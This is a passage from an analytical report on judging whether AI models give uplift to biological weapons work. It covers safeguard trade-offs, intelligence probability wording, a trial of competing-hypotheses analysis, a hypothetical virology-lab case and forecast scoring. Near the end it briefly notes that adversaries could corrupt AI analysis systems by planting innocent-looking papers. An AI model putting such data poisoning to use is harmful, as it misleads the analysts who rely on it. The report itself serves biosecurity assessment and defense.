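People who favour precaution stress that an engineered virus could spread far beyond its first victims, that laboratory trial results cover models more than a year old, and that developers can relax most safeguards later. Sceptics reply that people easily imagine a catastrophe but rarely notice the harm done by efforts to prevent it. For example, a patient whose treatment arrives a year late will never know that a filter delayed the research. They add that a company's refusal achieves little if an attacker can use another model.

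Righetti's estimate from earlier shows how far apart these views are. If AI passed both of his tests, it would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. A supporter of precaution who sees a 20% chance that AI has reached that level, and thinks blocking biology requests would prevent half of the deaths, would expect blocking to save 1,200 lives a year. A sceptic who sees a 2% chance, and thinks blocking would prevent only a tenth of the deaths because attackers would switch models, would expect it to save 24 lives a year.

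If blocking delayed medical research that would have saved 100 people a year, the supporter should still accept blocking and the sceptic should reject it. Both should accept monitoring that gave the same protection but did harm equivalent to the loss of 10 lives. They differ by a factor of ten on the probability and a factor of five on how effective blocking is. Researchers could narrow the second gap and reduce the uncertainty about harm by measuring how much work filters delay and how easily determined users get the same help elsewhere. They could do this without settling how dangerous AI is.

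## How should a judgment about uplift be made, worded and checked?

Analysts will keep disagreeing about how likely serious uplift is, but they can show how they reached their own figures, so that others can see which part to dispute. The eight steps below would have caught many of the errors over Iraq and yellow rain, and most of them also appear in the rules for American intelligence analysts:

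1. State the claim, and say what the help is compared with.
2. List the rival explanations.
3. Look for evidence that would differ between them.
4. Trace every report to its origin.
5. Estimate the chance that a search would have found a real program.
6. Give the probability and the confidence level separately.
7. Name what would change the judgment.
8. Record it so that someone can score it later.

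Nobody has tested these steps as a set, and the evidence for them varies. One reason to write them down is that intelligence analysts do not routinely work in a logical order, according to research cited by Dhami and Careless (2021) in *Development and Content Validation of the Analysis Support Guide*. They developed the guide to help and checked its content, but that check doesn't show that people who use it reach more accurate conclusions.

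### The American rules

The October 2002 estimate on Iraq expressed "high confidence" without explaining what that meant. According to the National Intelligence University, that estimate and the September 11 attacks led Congress in 2004 to require checks on whether intelligence reports express uncertainty properly. The rules that followed are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the office of the director of national intelligence has since amended. Analysts who describe a probability in words have to use a fixed scale:

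| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

ODNI also forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. The probability is how likely the event is, and the confidence level reflects how strong the evidence for that estimate is. Someone tossing a fair coin can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. An analyst with one doubtful source might also say 50%, but with low confidence, since the next report could change the figure a lot.

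Other rules require analysts to describe how good their sources are, separate facts from assumptions, assess alternatives and name signs that would change their minds. Analysts also have to explain any change from an earlier judgment. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to explain why it warned that the judgment on Claude Mythos 5 was unclear but did not repeat the warning for Mythos 5.1.

Describing a probability in words alone can mislead even careful readers. In 1961 American military planners thought the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had a "fair chance", and he took this to mean the odds were good. Readers may also interpret vague wording to fit their own opinions. When people estimated the probabilities implied by intelligence reports, their answers closely matched their personal forecasts, according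 to *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*.

Analysts have still been slow to use numbers. According to a CIA history, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976. Decades later, a practitioner who had written and edited thousands of assessments wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the official framework. The writer objected that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points, but the scale rarely requires such precision, because five of its seven bands are at least 10 points wide.

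### A popular technique that did not help

American and British agencies also teach a technique for comparing explanations, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to stop analysts from looking only for support for what they already believe. The analyst makes a grid of explanations and evidence, marks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and picks the explanation with the least evidence against it, regardless of how much evidence supports it.

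That rule can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose four reports strongly support the view that a laboratory makes weapons and one strongly conflicts with it. Almost nothing supports the view that the laboratory makes vaccines, but only one report conflicts with it, and only mildly. An analyst using ACH would conclude that the laboratory makes vaccines.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly assigned half the analysts to take a half-day's training in ACH and then use it, and let the others work however they liked. Every analyst read 12 facts about a captured man from an invented region, along with how common each of the region's four tribes was, and had to say which tribe he most probably came from.

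| | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Used the base rates | 12% | 52% |
| Considered how well each fact separated the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |

Guessing would have been right 25% of the time, so neither group did well. The analysts also gave a probability for each of the four tribes. These should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the control group. The ACH group's probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average and the control group's by 21, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance in such a small trial.

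Simple arithmetic helped much more than the technique did. Adjusting each analyst's figures to add up to 100% removed about a third of the error. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%, and groups of two or three gave most of the benefit of averaging. An agency could therefore gain a good deal of accuracy by averaging separate estimates from three analysts.

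Only a fifth of the ACH group followed the rule to count only evidence against a hypothesis, so the trial shows how the technique works in practice rather than as Heuer intended. Real evidence is also messier than the evidence used in tests. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, point out that earlier tests of ACH treated the evidence as perfectly accurate. Dhami and colleagues see no reason to expect a technique that fails on a tidy problem to work when the evidence is less clear.

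The trial gives some support to looking for evidence that separates the explanations, since the ACH group did this more often. But an analyst still has to combine that evidence properly, using base rates and likelihood ratios. Other aids have better support than ACH. In an experiment that Dhami and colleagues describe, people were less inclined to dismiss conflicting evidence after imagining how they would react if it pointed the other way. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) reports on a forecasting tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. Forecasters tended to be more accurate if they were trained in probability, worked in teams or updated their forecasts often.

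### The steps applied to one case

In a hypothetical case, an AI developer notices that an account at a foreign government's virology laboratory has been used for two months to ask a model how a virus evades the immune system. The model answered most of the questions and wrote software to analyse the results. Vaccine researchers also study this subject. The developer tells its own government, and an analyst there has to judge whether AI has helped a weapons program.

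The analyst first writes down the claim that, by 30 November 2026, the model had got the laboratory past a step in offensive weapons work that its staff could not have passed by then, even with the internet and other available AI models. For the claim to be true, the work must be offensive and the model must have removed an obstacle.

The rival explanations are that the laboratory is developing a vaccine or doing the defensive research that the treaty allows. The developer checks the account's records and rules out the possibility that the questions came from a reseller's other customers. The analyst could ask someone else to suggest the alarming explanations, so that their vividness doesn't make them seem likely. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes this kind of separation, in which some people write catastrophic scenarios and others assign the probabilities.

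Anthropic's sweep of similar institutions found mostly ordinary science, so the analyst starts with a 10% chance that the work is offensive. The analyst then looks for evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other. Questions about immune evasion are almost as likely under either, but a public register of research grants lists the project, which is less common for secret work.

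Three reports call the laboratory a weapons site, one from an ally, one from another agency and one from a newspaper. The analyst traces all three to one former employee who left in 2019, and so counts them once. A search of satellite images and purchase records found no sign of weapons testing, but biological programs can be small, and the analyst thinks the search had only a 20% chance of noticing a real one. These are the analyst's estimates:

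| Evidence | Probability if the work is offensive | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about immune evasion | 80% | 60% | 1.33 |
| Project listed in a public register | 30% | 90% | 0.33 |
| Former employee's report of weapons work | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Search that found nothing | 80% | 100% | 0.8 |

If the four pieces of evidence are independent, they raise the probability only from 10% to about 11%. Counting the former employee three times would have raised it to about 52%. The evidence is so weak overall that an analyst who started at 30% would have ended at about 31%. The final figure therefore comes almost entirely from the prior, and the written judgment has to make that clear.

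The developer's records show no case where the scientists were stuck and the model solved the problem. The staff are trained virologists who could have used another model. The analyst therefore estimates that, if the work is offensive, there is a 20% chance that this model removed an obstacle. That makes the whole claim about 2% likely.

### Good and bad wording

The analyst's final judgment could read:

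> The laboratory's project is very unlikely (about 11%) to be part of an offensive weapons program. There is almost no chance (about 2%) that by 30 November 2026 the model had got such a program past a step that its staff could not have passed with other available tools. Confidence in both judgments is low. They depend mainly on the finding that similar laboratories mostly do ordinary science. The only report of weapons work comes from one former employee who left in 2019, and the search would probably have missed a small program. Signs of weapons testing, or a second source with separate access, would raise both figures. Open publication of the full results would lower them. Conversations in which the model solved a problem that had stopped the scientists would raise the second figure.

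A bad version could come from the same file:

> We assess with high confidence that a state weapons laboratory is likely using AI to develop more dangerous viruses, according to multiple sources.

The laboratory did use AI, and three reports did mention weapons, but this sentence treats a weapons purpose as fact when the analyst gave it an 11% chance. The "multiple sources" are one person, as was mostly the case with Curveball. Nothing in the file shows that any virus became more dangerous. Combining "high confidence" with "likely" leaves readers unsure how probable the claim is. Without a comparison to what the laboratory could have done without AI, they may also assume that it needed AI.

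Even when a judgment is well made, officials still have to decide what to do about it. An 11% chance of offensive work might justify restricting the account but would not justify sanctions.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) is partly well worded. It rates AI-enabled coordination as only a "realistic possibility" for increasing the harm from catastrophic terrorism, and puts its low confidence in a separate column. But its main conclusion, that more non-great-power conflict is "likely or probable" to increase the expected harm, would be hard to score because even a tiny increase would make it true.

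### Keeping score

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that one intelligence unit made over about six years. In 94% of cases, the analysts had put the probability above 50% for an event that happened or below 50% for one that didn't. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right about 60% of the time.

One common score is the square of the gap between a forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, while the unit averaged 0.074. The analysts' main fault was that they were too cautious, especially on difficult and important questions. When they said 75%, for instance, 90% would have been more accurate. A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622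 forecasts, scored 2,013 of them, and found similar accuracy and caution.

These results are encouraging, but they may not carry over to secret weapons programs. The unit mostly forecast whether events would happen within about a year, and experts could then look up the outcomes. Analysts may never learn whether the invented laboratory's work was offensive. If they never find out whether their judgments were right, they can't correct a habit of being too alarmed or too relaxed.

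They can still score forecasts on related questions that will have an answer. The analyst in the invented case might give a 70% chance that the laboratory publishes the project's results by the end of 2027. One such forecast proves little, but dozens from different cases would begin to show a pattern. The questions have to be precise. About 20% of the numerical forecasts that Mandel and Barnes examined had unclear outcomes, usually because the analysts had not defined the event precisely enough. Agencies also seldom track outcomes, and some may be nervous about what the scores would show.

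The Belfer Center's pre-mortem, published on 15 October 2026, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur. Publishing them in advance makes it harder for anyone to claim after an attack that they had expected all of its details. But the predictions don't estimate how likely an attack is, so a year without one would not test them.

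The predictions also all concern one event, the first attack, so getting seven of nine right would be weaker evidence of skill than getting seven right about nine separate events. If that attack were a cyberattack, the score would be little evidence of how well anyone judges biological weapons. People who plan to score the predictions should agree now on what counts as "major" and "AI-enabled", because after an attack many of them will have reasons to stretch or narrow both terms.

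### Who should check the judgment

Different groups could check different numbers in the invented case. Outside virologists know how often civilian laboratories ask about immune evasion, so they could correct the 60% in the table. An intelligence agency could question the former employee again. The developer could search the conversations for problems the model solved, and a government AI institute could give the same problems to other models to see whether they would have done as well. Outsiders can also gather new evidence, as Juelich did by interviewing former members of Boko Haram.

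Agencies also need internal checks, because outsiders will never see some of the sources. ODNI requires them to review finished reports regularly against its standards. It also has an independent ombuds, whom analysts can approach in confidence about bias or political pressure. Such an official might have helped the officers who doubted Curveball. AI developers could adopt similar rules for their own threat reports. Speakers at a February 2020 conference were already discussing how private firms and universities apply the American standards (*Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference*, 2020).

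Governments and AI developers already have some ways to share information. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the industry's main government contact for testing and joint research, according to CTC Sentinel (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute contributes to MI5's new threat centre, and Anthropic passed some of its findings on biology users to governments and other companies. Developers also work together through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) says that no single organisation can manage the risks that arise when AI agents operate specialised biological tools. The paper calls for more information sharing but leaves most of the details to future work.

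Agencies and developers can share what a model can do more easily than what a particular customer did with it. An agency that asks a developer about one laboratory reveals whom it suspects, and perhaps how it found out. The developer may not have kept the conversations, and could harm innocent scientists by identifying them. Companies are also reluctant to show competitors or regulators where their safeguards failed, and no US federal law requires them to report users' questions about biological weapons.

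An agency could hide its interest in one laboratory by asking about fifty at once, but the developer would then have to search the records of many customers whom nobody suspects. Even full cooperation between one agency and one developer would leave gaps in the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum warns that signs of misuse may be scattered across software, data and specialised tools, and that AI developers cannot monitor all of those tools.

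### AI as the analyst's assistant

AI can also help with the assessment itself. Kathleen Vogel, who has long studied the role of tacit knowledge in weapons work, writes in a 2026 article for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, that AI could search scientific papers, patents, purchase records and satellite images for signs of illicit research. She thinks it could also process data on disease outbreaks quickly enough to give early warning of an attack. President Trump has called for an AI-based system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

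In the invented case, an AI system might have found the entry in the grant register within minutes, or noticed that the three reports shared the same odd details. Such searches could also raise the probability of detection, so finding nothing would be more informative. But a system that screened thousands of innocent laboratories would produce mostly false alarms, as filters for dangerous users do.

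Vogel's main reservation is that these systems work with recorded information. They are poor at judging tacit skill and at inferring why a government or group is doing the research. They would therefore help least with the two hardest questions about the laboratory: what its staff intend and whether they can do the practical work.

She also warns that AI systems can invent facts, and that an enemy can corrupt their data. A government with a secret program could publish innocent-looking papers for these systems to find. An analyst who traces each claim to its original source would catch many invented facts, but a planted paper is a real document and would pass that check.

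Vogel recommends that people and AI systems work together so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. Agencies can test whether this improves judgments by giving analysts cases with known answers and letting a randomly chosen half of the analysts use AI. Dhami and colleagues tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in much the same way.
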